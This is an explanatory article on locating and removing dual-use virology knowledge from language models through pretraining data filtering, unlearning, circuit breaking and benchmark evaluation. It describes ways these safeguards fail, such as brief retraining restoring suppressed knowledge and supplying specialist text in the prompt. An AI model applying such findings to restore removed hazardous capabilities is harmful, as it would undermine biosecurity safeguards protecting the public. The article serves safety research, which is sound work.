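# Virology knowledge in language models: where it lies in the training data and in the weights

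## What it means to ask where virology knowledge is

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text continues. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, and it picks up much of the subject matter along with grammar and style. Virology, the study of viruses, reaches a model through research papers, textbooks, news reports about epidemics, and many web pages that mention viruses only in passing. Virology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve a good purpose or a harmful one. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the knowledge needed for a biological weapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine.

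Suppose a developer wants a model that can explain vaccines to patients and tutor medical students, but that lacks the virology most open to misuse. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that refusals and output filters leave that knowledge in the model, and a determined user may get around them. To remove it, the developer has to know which text to leave out of training, or which of the trained model's billions of weights to change. Both are hard to determine, and a basic fact, such as what a virus is, can be harder to remove than a specialized detail.

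In 2026 the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic found that its older models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but it has put its newer and more capable ones under tighter rules. In February, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Four of the novices who could use the leading models of mid-2025 (5.2%) completed the core tasks of producing a virus, compared with five of those who had the internet alone (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but with so few finishers the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

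### How text turns into weights

The pretraining corpus is the text on which a developer first trains a model. The model processes this text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. "Cell" is usually a single token, while a long technical name may take five or six.

Training repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. If the model gives "cells" a probability of 0.8 in the sentence "Viruses multiply only inside living cells", the loss at that token is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If a research paper then names a particular viral protein, and the model gives the name a probability of only 0.05, the loss there is 3.00, and the average over the two tokens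 is 1.61. Each time the probability of a token halves, its loss rises by 0.69.

A researcher who removes virology knowledge from a model wants its loss to rise on virology text and stay the same on other text. But most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary English or general science, so the model may lose much of its virology knowledge while its average loss on the paper rises only slightly.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and each block in turn adds something to that vector. Within a block, the attention part moves information between positions in the text. At the word "it", for instance, attention can bring in the fact that the sentence began with a virus. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector x by one matrix, passes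 the results through a simple nonlinear function f, and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

The numbers in the middle, f(W₁ · x), are the layer's neurons, and the entries of the matrices are weights. In a common simplified picture, a neuron becomes active when the text has some feature, such as being about infection, and the second matrix then adds whatever usually goes with that feature. Few real neurons are this simple, and many respond to several unrelated things, but the picture has still shaped practice. When Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge from trained models, they changed only MLP weights, reasoning that these encode what a model knows. But attention also has weights, and the architecture doesn't prevent them from encoding virology knowledge.

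How the weights come by their values explains most of the difficulty. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The update applies to the whole model at once. One textbook page about viruses shifts a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and the next document, such as a recipe or a court ruling, shifts many of the same weights again. When training ends, each weight equals its random starting value plus the sum of these shifts, with no record of which document contributed what. Anthropic's researchers describe virology knowledge under ordinary training as "diffusing across the whole network".

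### Three meanings of "where"

Asking where a model's knowledge of viruses is can mean asking which documents contain it, which documents cause the model to have it, or which weights carry it. These questions have separate answers, and much confusion comes from taking an answer to one as an answer to another.

Finding the documents that contain virology doesn't require a model. A person can read them and decide, or a program can search for characteristic words. Some cases are hard, such as a long news digest with one paragraph on a vaccine, but looking at the text is still enough to decide them.

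Measuring a document's causal effect on a model requires comparing two models. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a document's exact influence as the difference between the original model and one retrained without that document. Each comparison requires a full training run, so the method is impractical for any useful number of documents. Researchers therefore use influence functions, which are formulas that estimate the effect of retraining from gradients.

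Influence estimates suggest that models often learn a fact from documents that do not state it. *Under the Influence* (2026) examines models trained on Wikipedia and, for each of a set of simple facts, the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both of the things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, while 66% mentioned just one. These are estimates, and the facts are not about viruses, so the percentages may not carry over to virology. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a developer who deleted every sentence stating a fact would leave most of its most influential sentences in the training data.

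When many documents repeat a fact, one of them can also contain the fact without noticeably affecting whether the model knows it. Thousands of pages say that viruses need a host cell. If the developer removed any one of them and trained the model again, it would know the fact just as well. By the strict definition, then, no single page has a noticeable influence, even though the model clearly learns the fact from the pages together. If a detail appears in only three papers, removing one may well make a difference. For widely repeated facts, it makes more sense to ask about the influence of groups of documents, and the relevant group may be very large.

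Researchers usually check whether particular weights hold virology knowledge by ablation, which means setting those weights to zero and observing what the model can no longer do. Worse performance on virology text does not prove that the weights were specific to virology, since they may also help with grammar or with scientific prose in general, so the researcher needs to measure other subjects too. The term "localization" covers both searching a finished model for the weights that carry a subject and arranging the training so that chosen weights come to carry it. Success at the second is little evidence of where virology knowledge lies in an ordinary model.

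These distinctions matter because each practical remedy relies on one of the answers. Data filtering removes documents from the corpus before training. Developers normally select these documents by content, hoping that the ones about virology are also the ones that produce the model's knowledge of it. Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already trained on everything, and it can succeed only to the extent that the changes leave the model's knowledge of other subjects intact.

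### Definitions, papers and skill at the bench

"Virology knowledge" is itself a loose term. It covers at least three things, which sit in different places and call for different tests.

A definitional fact is a basic statement of what something is, such as that a virus is an infectious agent that cannot reproduce without a host cell. Such facts appear in encyclopedias, schoolbooks and newspapers, usually in everyday words. Specialist literature knowledge is what researchers report to one another, such as the function of a particular gene or what a particular assay measures. Far fewer documents contain it, and they can be identified by their vocabulary. Practical laboratory know-how is the ability to make an experiment work and to see why it has failed. Some of this appears in published methods, but much of it passes from person to person at the bench without being written down, so models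 have no text to learn it from.

WMDP-Bio, the most common test in this area, mainly covers knowledge from the specialist literature. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li and colleagues assembled at a cost of more than $200,000. The biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Only 228 of them are classed as dual-use virology. Others cover topics such as the history of biological weapons and the viral vectors used in gene therapy, so a WMDP-Bio score is not strictly a virology score.

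Li and colleagues first set out how a person might misuse biology, then had academics and technical consultants write questions on what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. To stay close to hazardous knowledge without publishing any, the writers asked about its precursors, neighbours and components, aiming for a level beyond general biology but short of instructions for weapons. Experts removed whatever they considered sensitive, two further specialists reviewed each biology question for sensitive material, and outside lawyers assessed the set against American export rules.

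The value of testing proxy knowledge depends on whether it rises and falls with the sensitive knowledge it stands in for. Li and colleagues could check this because they had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested one model, Zephyr-7B, on the public and private questions before and after unlearning, and its accuracy on the two sets was similar each time. This is encouraging, but it rests on one fairly small model and one method of removal. Researchers have since corrected the public set, because models could answer some of its questions correctly from the wording of the options alone. Li and colleagues also note that a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge for misuse, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows.

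Practical know-how is the province of the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the test, puts it at 322 questions, developed with 57 expert virologists. Many include images, and many come from problems that the experts had met in their own experiments. The writers also tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. (The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions, and adds the useful caution that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.)

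People find the test hard. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), experts without AI assistance averaged 22.2%, partly because respondents score on a question only if they pick out every correct statement. Novices averaged 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with language models. Only ten people did the study's written tests, so the evidence is thin, but the gap between the two novice groups is wide. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

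The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence against the simple view that practical know-how was in the corpus and the models absorbed it. Participants spent eight weeks pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The models they used had no safety classifiers switched on, so blocked answers do not explain the poor results. Model assistance seemed to help somewhat with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with it succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that part of the skill comes from watching someone do the work.

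Tacit skill is only part of the explanation. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire. So the models' written knowledge also had gaps, which the novices were poorly placed to notice. The Virology Capabilities Test is best read as a measure of know-how that somebody has put into words, which is the only kind that filtering or unlearning could affect.

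The standard tests reveal little about whether a model knows definitional facts. The closest is the virology section of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Li and colleagues treat this section as a measure of introductory virology, but it does not isolate definitions. To find out whether a model still has a particular basic fact, a researcher has to measure the model's loss on a sentence that states the fact, or ask the model about it directly.

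### How to tell whether a removal has worked

Any attempt to remove knowledge from a model starts with a forget set, which holds the content to be removed, and a retain set, which holds text on which the model should perform as well as before. The choice of these sets largely determines what "virology" means in the experiment. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the research papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. They also collected general biology papers as a retain set, but used Wikipedia text instead because their unlearning method worked better when the two sets were clearly different. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the MMLU virology section dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, while its accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. The retain set had done little to protect elementary virology, so the model lost it along with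 the specialist material.

When a filter picks out the text, recall and precision measure how well it does so. Imagine a corpus of one million documents, of which 1,000 contain dual-use virology. The filter flags 4,000 documents, and 900 of these are relevant. Its recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, and its precision is 900 out of 4,000, or 22.5%. The 3,100 documents flagged by mistake may include immunology that a medical model needs. A model may still learn any fact that most of the 100 missed documents repeat. A stricter filter usually improves one number and worsens the other. Both numbers depend on labels that record what a document contains, so a filter with perfect precision and recall could still pass every page that helps to teach a fact without stating it.

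Finally, a low score after unlearning does not show that the knowledge has gone, because the weights may still hold it in a form that no longer affects the model's answers. A relearning test checks for this by training the altered model briefly on the removed subject and measuring how quickly its performance recovers. Recovery alone proves little, since any capable model can learn virology from enough virology text, so the altered model should be compared with one that never saw the subject in training. If the altered model recovers much faster, its knowledge was suppressed and not removed. Li and colleagues had changed only three layers and suspected that their method might obscure knowledge more than erase it. Further training did restore their model's performance, but they reported this test only for cybersecurity. Their biology results therefore do not show whether the model had lost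 its introductory virology or had only stopped producing it.

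## Finding dual-use biology in a web-scale corpus: the Deep Ignorance study

To compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the subject, a researcher has to train the second model, and must first find the documents on that subject among hundreds of millions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of such a search in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched a whole pretraining corpus for the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests and removed the documents they found. Then they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full corpus and some on what was left. The models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, so the differences between them come mainly from the missing documents. The search, like WMDP-Bio, covered more than virology, and none of the figures below is for virology alone.

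### Web pages and papers in the corpus

Training ran in two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens (about 410 million documents) from DCLM, a quality-filtered collection of English web pages. The second, called annealing, used another 50 billion tokens. Developers use annealing to end training on text that is richer in facts and exercises than the web at large. Half of the annealing data was DCLM pages not used in the first stage, and the other half came from more specialized sources.

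| Source in the annealing stage | Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Documents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Web pages | 25.00 | 50.0% | 20.5 |
| pes2o | Academic papers from Semantic Scholar | 11.45 | 22.9% | 31.1 |
| Flan | Exercises in following instructions | 8.43 | 16.9% | 28.6 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 3.68 | 7.4% | 6.2 |
| StackExchange | Questions and answers | 1.41 | 2.8% | 2.5 |
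| Camel | Science problems with solutions | 0.03 | 0.06% | 0.06 |

The academic collection supplies 22.9% of the annealing tokens but only 2.1% of all 550 billion training tokens. Web pages supply 525 billion, 46 times as many. The published breakdown does not sort the papers by field, but biomedical papers from this collection must make up less than 2.1% of the training text, though copies and excerpts on ordinary web pages add to that. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately included more science than the mixture they based theirs on, so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on WMDP-Bio for a drop after filtering to be measurable.

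The academic documents are also short. They average about 370 tokens, which suggests that most are abstracts, while a DCLM page averages about 1,220.

### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues started from the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, which Li and colleagues had collected as their forget set. They had Llama 3.3 70B go through 15,231 of these papers and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, leaving out general scientific words and words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. In a second pass, the same model checked each term individually for relevance to biological risk. The researchers then compared the WMDP-Bio papers with papers on general biology and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the WMDP-Bio papers. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus. This step is only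 a text search, so it takes very little compute.

Documents with two or more terms can go on to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that assigns each text a probability of containing proxy knowledge. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, of which 67,517 counted as proxy knowledge. Because a classifier trained only on papers might have learned little more than how to recognize papers, they had a language model rewrite each proxy paper as an article, a lecture and an exam. They also added about 60,000 web pages flagged by the blocklist and then labelled by Llama 3.3 70B, which was instructed to count borderline cases as proxy knowledge.

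The classifier removes a document if the probability exceeds a very strict cut-off of 0.0105, or just over 1%. It removes a long document entirely if even one passage exceeds that level. O'Brien and colleagues chose this value because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents, and they say they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

Deep Ignorance describes two main filtered models. For the strong-filter model, the blocklist alone was used in both training stages, removing every document with two or more blocked terms. The weak-filter model's web data was filtered the same way, but its annealing data kept blocklisted documents that the classifier had cleared. Running both the blocklist and the classifier on both stages, which required the most computation of any arrangement, added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

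Both steps target the vocabulary and content of specialist research. A schoolbook sentence stating a definitional fact, such as that viruses multiply only inside living cells, uses everyday words that the blocklist omits by design. The filter therefore removes such a sentence only if the same document happens to contain two specialist terms.

### How much each step flagged

The blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the main web mixture, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% in the annealing mixture, or about 8.3 million. Adding the classifier reduced the annealing figure to 4.96%. The researchers also released a model with the classifier's cut-off raised to 0.5, so that the filter removed a document only if it was more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge. That filter removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

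Surprisingly, the blocklist flagged almost the same share of ordinary web pages as of a mixture in which a third of the documents are academic. Length is probably part of the reason, because a page of 1,220 tokens is more likely to contain two stray terms than an abstract of 370. With the cut-off at 0.5, which should leave fewer accidental matches, the rate for the science-heavy mixture was more than twice the rate for web pages.

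The published shares also give a rough upper limit on how much of the academic collection the blocklist flagged. If it flagged the web pages in the annealing mixture at the same 8.42% as before, and nothing in Wikipedia, Flan or the other small sources, then the remaining 6.6 million flagged documents would all be academic and would make up 21% of that collection. The true share must be somewhat lower, because the blocklist did flag some documents in those other sources. So at least about four in five academic documents passed even the blocklist, the cruder filter.

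At the 0.5 cut-off, the filter removed about 3.9 million documents from the web mixture and 1.8 million from the annealing mixture, so more than two thirds of the documents that the classifier rated as likely to contain proxy knowledge were in the general web crawl. Specialist papers are much denser in such knowledge, but a developer who left out only the academic collection would keep most of the flagged documents.

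### Virology papers, oil prices and basketball

As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the full set of documents they removed, but an appendix includes two random examples from each source in the annealing mixture, all removed by the two-step filter. The examples are few, and the researchers describe the appendix's analysis as modest, but the examples give a good idea of what can make up a percentage of flagged documents.

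Most of the removed annealing documents came from the academic collection, often biomedical, public health and virology papers. Of the two examples, one reviews whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, and the other measures small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis patients. Both are ordinary medical research that a model for doctors and medical students should know.

The web pages that the filter removed included scientific articles and a great deal of pandemic news. Deep Ignorance gives two examples, an explanation of how immune cells damage transplanted lungs and a market report on how oil prices responded to a new coronavirus variant. The filter also removed a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics and another on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. From StackExchange, it removed a question about gene sequencing in single cells and one from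 a programmer who wanted to protect compiled code. The researchers think most of the StackExchange removals were mistakes.

The Flan examples are French translation exercises, including one about drought monitoring, and an exercise in summarizing a popular article on the deadliest viral diseases. The classifier may misjudge translations because it was trained only on English text. The popular article is more relevant here because models can learn basic facts about viruses from such text. The filter removes some of this text, but nobody has measured how much, and the design of the blocklist suggests that most of it stays.

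Some of these losses occur because the filter removes whole documents. It can remove an entire page on the oil market because the page mentions a virus variant once. For that reason, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

### What the 44% precision figure measures

Later researchers often cite this filter's error rate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues reaches only 44% precision at 98% recall, and that this led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. Both numbers are in the original paper, but they describe the blocklist, not the classifier. The 8% is the share of web documents that the blocklist flagged, and the 44% is its precision on a separate test set of 30,330 documents that O'Brien and colleagues assembled.

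That test set is very unlike the web. Of its 30,330 documents, 10,809 (36%) are proxy documents. Most of the others are papers on general biology and other academic subjects, along with rewritten versions of some of them. A third of the others (6,637) are web pages that O'Brien and colleagues took from those the blocklist had flagged, and in which Llama then found no proxy knowledge. The blocklist was therefore certain to be wrong on these pages. Without the Llama-labelled pages, precision on the same test rises to 58%.

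Precision depends on how common the subject is as well as on the quality of the filter. If p is the share of relevant documents, r the recall, and f the share of irrelevant documents that the filter flags by mistake, then

precision = r·p ÷ (r·p + f·(1 − p))

On the test set, p is 0.36 and r is 0.98, so the reported precision of 44% implies that f is about 0.69. These values don't carry over to the corpus. If the blocklist flagged 69% of irrelevant web pages, it would have removed most of the corpus, but it removed 8.42%.

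The web pages that Llama labelled give a better estimate. Of about 75,000 pages, all flagged by the blocklist, Llama put 8,538 (11.4%) in the proxy class. If they are a fair sample of the removed web pages, roughly one in nine of those removed was relevant, and relevant pages made up about 0.96% of the web mixture (11.4% of 8.42%). The classifier's figure at the 0.5 cut-off is almost the same, at 0.94%, but the classifier had learned partly from Llama's labels, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

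Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 web pages contain proxy knowledge. With 98% recall, the blocklist finds 980 of them. It flags 8,420 pages in total, so 7,440 of these are irrelevant and precision is 11.6%. If the subject were ten times rarer, with 100 relevant pages, and the blocklist's error rates stayed the same, it would find 98 relevant pages and flag about 7,500 irrelevant ones. Precision would fall to 1.3% because there would be far fewer relevant pages to find and about as many false positives. A developer searching for a narrow part of virology should expect lower precision for this reason.

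If the blocklist's precision on the web had been 44%, then 3.7% of all pages, or about 15 million documents, would have contained proxy knowledge. The usual citation therefore makes the blocklist look considerably more accurate on the web than it probably was. It also makes the two-step filter look cruder than it was, because the classifier exists to reduce the blocklist's false positives. The paper does not report the classifier's precision or recall.

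The 98% recall figure is at least as doubtful. The relevant documents in the test set were papers, rewritten papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged and so could not miss. Recall on ordinary web text is therefore unknown. A web page that explains the same material in plain language might contain none of the 6,178 terms, and the test set could not have included such a page. Even at 98% recall, the blocklist would have missed more than 70,000 relevant pages in a corpus of this size.

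### What the filtered models still knew

The effect of filtering on the models is a more direct test of the search than any score for the filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on several forms of WMDP-Bio. They also measured general ability with MMLU and three other tests, which cover everyday physical reasoning, predicting a passage's last word, and choosing a sensible continuation. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25% on every form of WMDP-Bio.

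| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 questions with shortcuts | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The 868 questions without them | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Cloze version, 1,076 questions | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The strong-filter model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, and the weak-filter model lost almost nothing. The weak-filter model's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on the last-word test. That gain should not count for much, because scores on the same test rose by eight to ten points in a separate experiment after some practice on multiple-choice exercises. Filtering removed about one document in twelve, most of them probably harmless, without visible damage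 to the model.

On the full WMDP-Bio, the strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and the weak filter removed 42%. On the questions without shortcuts, the strong filter removed 47% and the weak filter 51%. The effect was much larger on the cloze version, where the strong-filter model scored no better than chance and the weak-filter model scored less than two points above it.

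None of these tests includes basic definitional questions, such as what a virus is. O'Brien and colleagues tested benign knowledge separately with high-school and college biology questions, but they left out MMLU's virology section because it overlaps too much with WMDP-Bio. The study is therefore good evidence that removing documents can remove specialist knowledge, but it provides no direct evidence about definitional facts.

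### Why the question format matters

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly just by comparing the four options. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer options without the questions, the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The 405 shortcut questions are those that all three models got right this way. O'Brien and colleagues call the other 868 the robust subset.

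Dropping these questions still leaves some clues, because questions that one or two of the models guessed correctly remain. The best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 54.67% without seeing any questions, or about 696 correct answers. Subtracting the 405 shortcut questions leaves 291 correct answers among the remaining 868, or 33.5%. This is almost exactly what the filtered models scored when they could see the questions. Llama 3.3 is a much more capable model and may be better at exploiting such clues, so the match alone proves nothing. But a filtered model might score 34% on the robust subset without knowing any of the answers.

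The cloze version takes away the comparison. The prompt contains only the question, and a program measures how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation. Since long answers would otherwise have an automatic disadvantage, it averages over the n tokens of the answer:

score = (1/n) × the sum of ln p(token), each token given the question and the tokens before it

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. To do well on the rest, a model must assign a higher probability to the right answer than to three plausible wrong ones, without seeing the options together.

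The cloze format is harder for every model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open model, scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test and 46.3% on the cloze version, so part of the gap between the formats in the filtered models is not due to filtering. The cloze format may also miss some real knowledge, since a model may recognize a correct answer among four without being likely to produce its exact wording. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards explaining what remains in the multiple-choice results by clues and general test skill, and two further findings support this explanation.

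The first came from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. If filtering had only made the models less familiar with biology exams, this practice should have closed the gap. Deep Ignorance trained both the unfiltered and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from which the blocklist had removed the relevant biology. Each model gained about two points on the robust subset, so the ten-point gap between them remained.

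The other finding came from a failed experiment. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the proxy papers so that their advanced biology was wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing stage, hoping to lower the filtered models' scores further. The scores often rose instead. The false papers still contained the field's vocabulary and style, and the researchers suspect that familiarity with these helped the models exploit clues in the tests. If they are right, training on text that states none of the answers correctly can raise a model's WMDP-Bio score.

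### More training, and answers in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested relearning by training their models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which adjusts a finished model so that text on the forbidden subject disrupts its internal processing. Before any further training, circuit breaking had done about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze version.

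Filtering withstood further training better than circuit breaking did. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by EleutherAI, the open-model research group behind the project, reports that the model with circuit breaking returned to its earlier level after a small amount of training. The filtered models also improved, but they remained below the unfiltered model throughout. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Evidently, circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that was still in the weights, while the filtered models' weights held much less of that knowledge.

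EleutherAI calls this "resistance" rather than "robustness" because nobody expects a filtered model to stay ignorant however much further training it gets. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 300 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.05% of the models' training data. They argue that the main obstacle for a malicious user would be assembling good material, but they did not test this.

How long a filtered model stays ignorant also depends on the measure used. *DETER* (2026) studies smaller models trained without medical text. For the largest of these, about 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to bring loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* is 300 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many. The results do not contradict each other, because the models, subject and filters all differ. Average loss may also recover sooner than the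 ability to answer questions on the content, since most tokens in a medical paper are ordinary prose.

Filtering worked for this subject, although other researchers had found that removing toxic text made some models no safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because toxicity is a general tendency that needs no precise information, while scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. This description of scientific knowledge fits specialist detail but not a fact as widely repeated as viruses' need for a host cell, so their hypothesis gives no reason to expect that a filter of this kind would remove that fact.

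Filtering also did little to stop the models from using information given in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. The filtered models answered at nearly chance level without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, because it interferes with any text on the subject, wherever it comes from. The filtered models had evidently kept enough English and basic science to find an answer in a specialist abstract, as one would expect if the filter had left elementary biology mostly in place. This is only indirect evidence that it did, because the questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract.

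This can be an advantage for a company that runs its own model, because the company could leave the specialist knowledge out of the weights and supply it from a separate database to users it trusts. A developer who publishes the weights cannot control who gives the model information or what they give it.

Models that lack knowledge of a subject are also useful for tracing where that knowledge comes from. *Bergson* (2026) describes training the strong-filter model on a mixture of mainly proxy text and then estimating how much each token contributed to its performance on WMDP-Bio. Leaving out the tokens with the highest estimates raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. Even within specialist text, some tokens seem to contribute much more than others to performance on the test.

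### Anthropic's filter and what developers disclose

Anthropic published its own filtering study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), in the same month. The researchers looked for harmful information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so virology was only a small part of the target. They tried six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for names to a large language model with written rules on what to flag. Since they had no labelled documents, they tested the classifiers on a language model's answers to harmless and harmful exam questions.

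The large model with written rules did best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall in one number, with a maximum of 1). But it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, that had scored 0.94. When they added the large model as a second check, the score on dangerous knowledge of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. As with the 44% figure, a score on a specially made test set is weak evidence of how a filter will do on the corpus.

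With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that the study reports. Scores on tests of prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. By the same measure, the two filters of O'Brien and colleagues reduced the advantage by 42% and 46% on the full WMDP-Bio, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic's unfiltered model scored much lower to begin with and its filter targeted a wider range of subjects. Chen and colleagues also report no results comparable to those on the robust subset or the cloze version, so some of the remaining 5.8 points may come from clues in the answer options.

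The Anthropic study describes how the filter worked and how the company evaluated it, but not how many documents it removed or how large the models were. This is still more detail than developers usually publish. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose publications mentioned filtering for harmful content. They said that none of these publications gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how, how much, and how well the filtering had worked. EleutherAI says the same of the documentation for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, and attributes this lack of detail to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Outsiders can rarely supply the missing information through their own experiments, because pretraining is expensive. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* alone took a $476,000 computing contract, and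 the resulting models were well short of the best at their size.

Developers of models for biological sequences have been more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Such exclusions are easier to state, and probably easier to carry out, because sequence databases normally record which organism a sequence comes from. Web pages have no such label, so a developer who wants to remove virology has to decide page by page what counts.

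## Relevant passages inside ordinary documents: filtering by token

Many pages that say something about viruses are mainly about something else. A news story about a school may explain in two sentences what causes influenza, and a general biology textbook may give viruses a few pages out of several hundred. A document filter must keep or discard each text whole, which is a problem even if the developer judges every page correctly. Rathi and Radford's filter instead decides separately for each token.

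### Medicine as a stand-in for virology

They removed medicine because fairly small models learn it well enough for a loss of knowledge to show, whereas tests of hazardous knowledge are too hard for such models. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, and "virology, immunology, pathology, and disease". It excludes public health, epidemiology, and genetics or biochemistry without a medical use. The filter therefore covers virology, but none of the main results is for virology alone.

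Medicine resembles virology in the ways most relevant to token filtering, since both range from household facts to specialist detail and blend into general biology. But medicine is far more common. Rathi and Radford's document classifier classified 18% of documents as medical, while only about 1% of the web pages in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus seem to have contained proxy knowledge. A token filter for dual-use virology would therefore probably be less precise than the one for medicine.

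### Three invented documents

Suppose a corpus consists of a review of influenza vaccines (1,000 tokens, 600 of them about viruses), a textbook chapter on cells (3,000 tokens, 150 about viruses) and a news story on a school's budget (1,000 tokens, 40 about viruses). That makes 790 tokens about viruses and 4,210 about other things.

| Filter | Virus tokens missed | Other tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
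| Removes documents that are more than half about viruses | 190 | 400 |
| Removes documents with any passage about viruses | 0 | 4,210 |
| Removes single tokens, finding 90% of those about viruses and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest | 79 | 84 |

The lenient document filter removes the review but misses everything in the textbook and the newspaper, where definitional facts usually appear. The strict filter catches those facts but removes too much other text for the corpus to remain useful. A token filter can in principle remove the relevant sentence from a textbook and keep the rest, but the error rates in the table are invented and don't show how well this works in practice.

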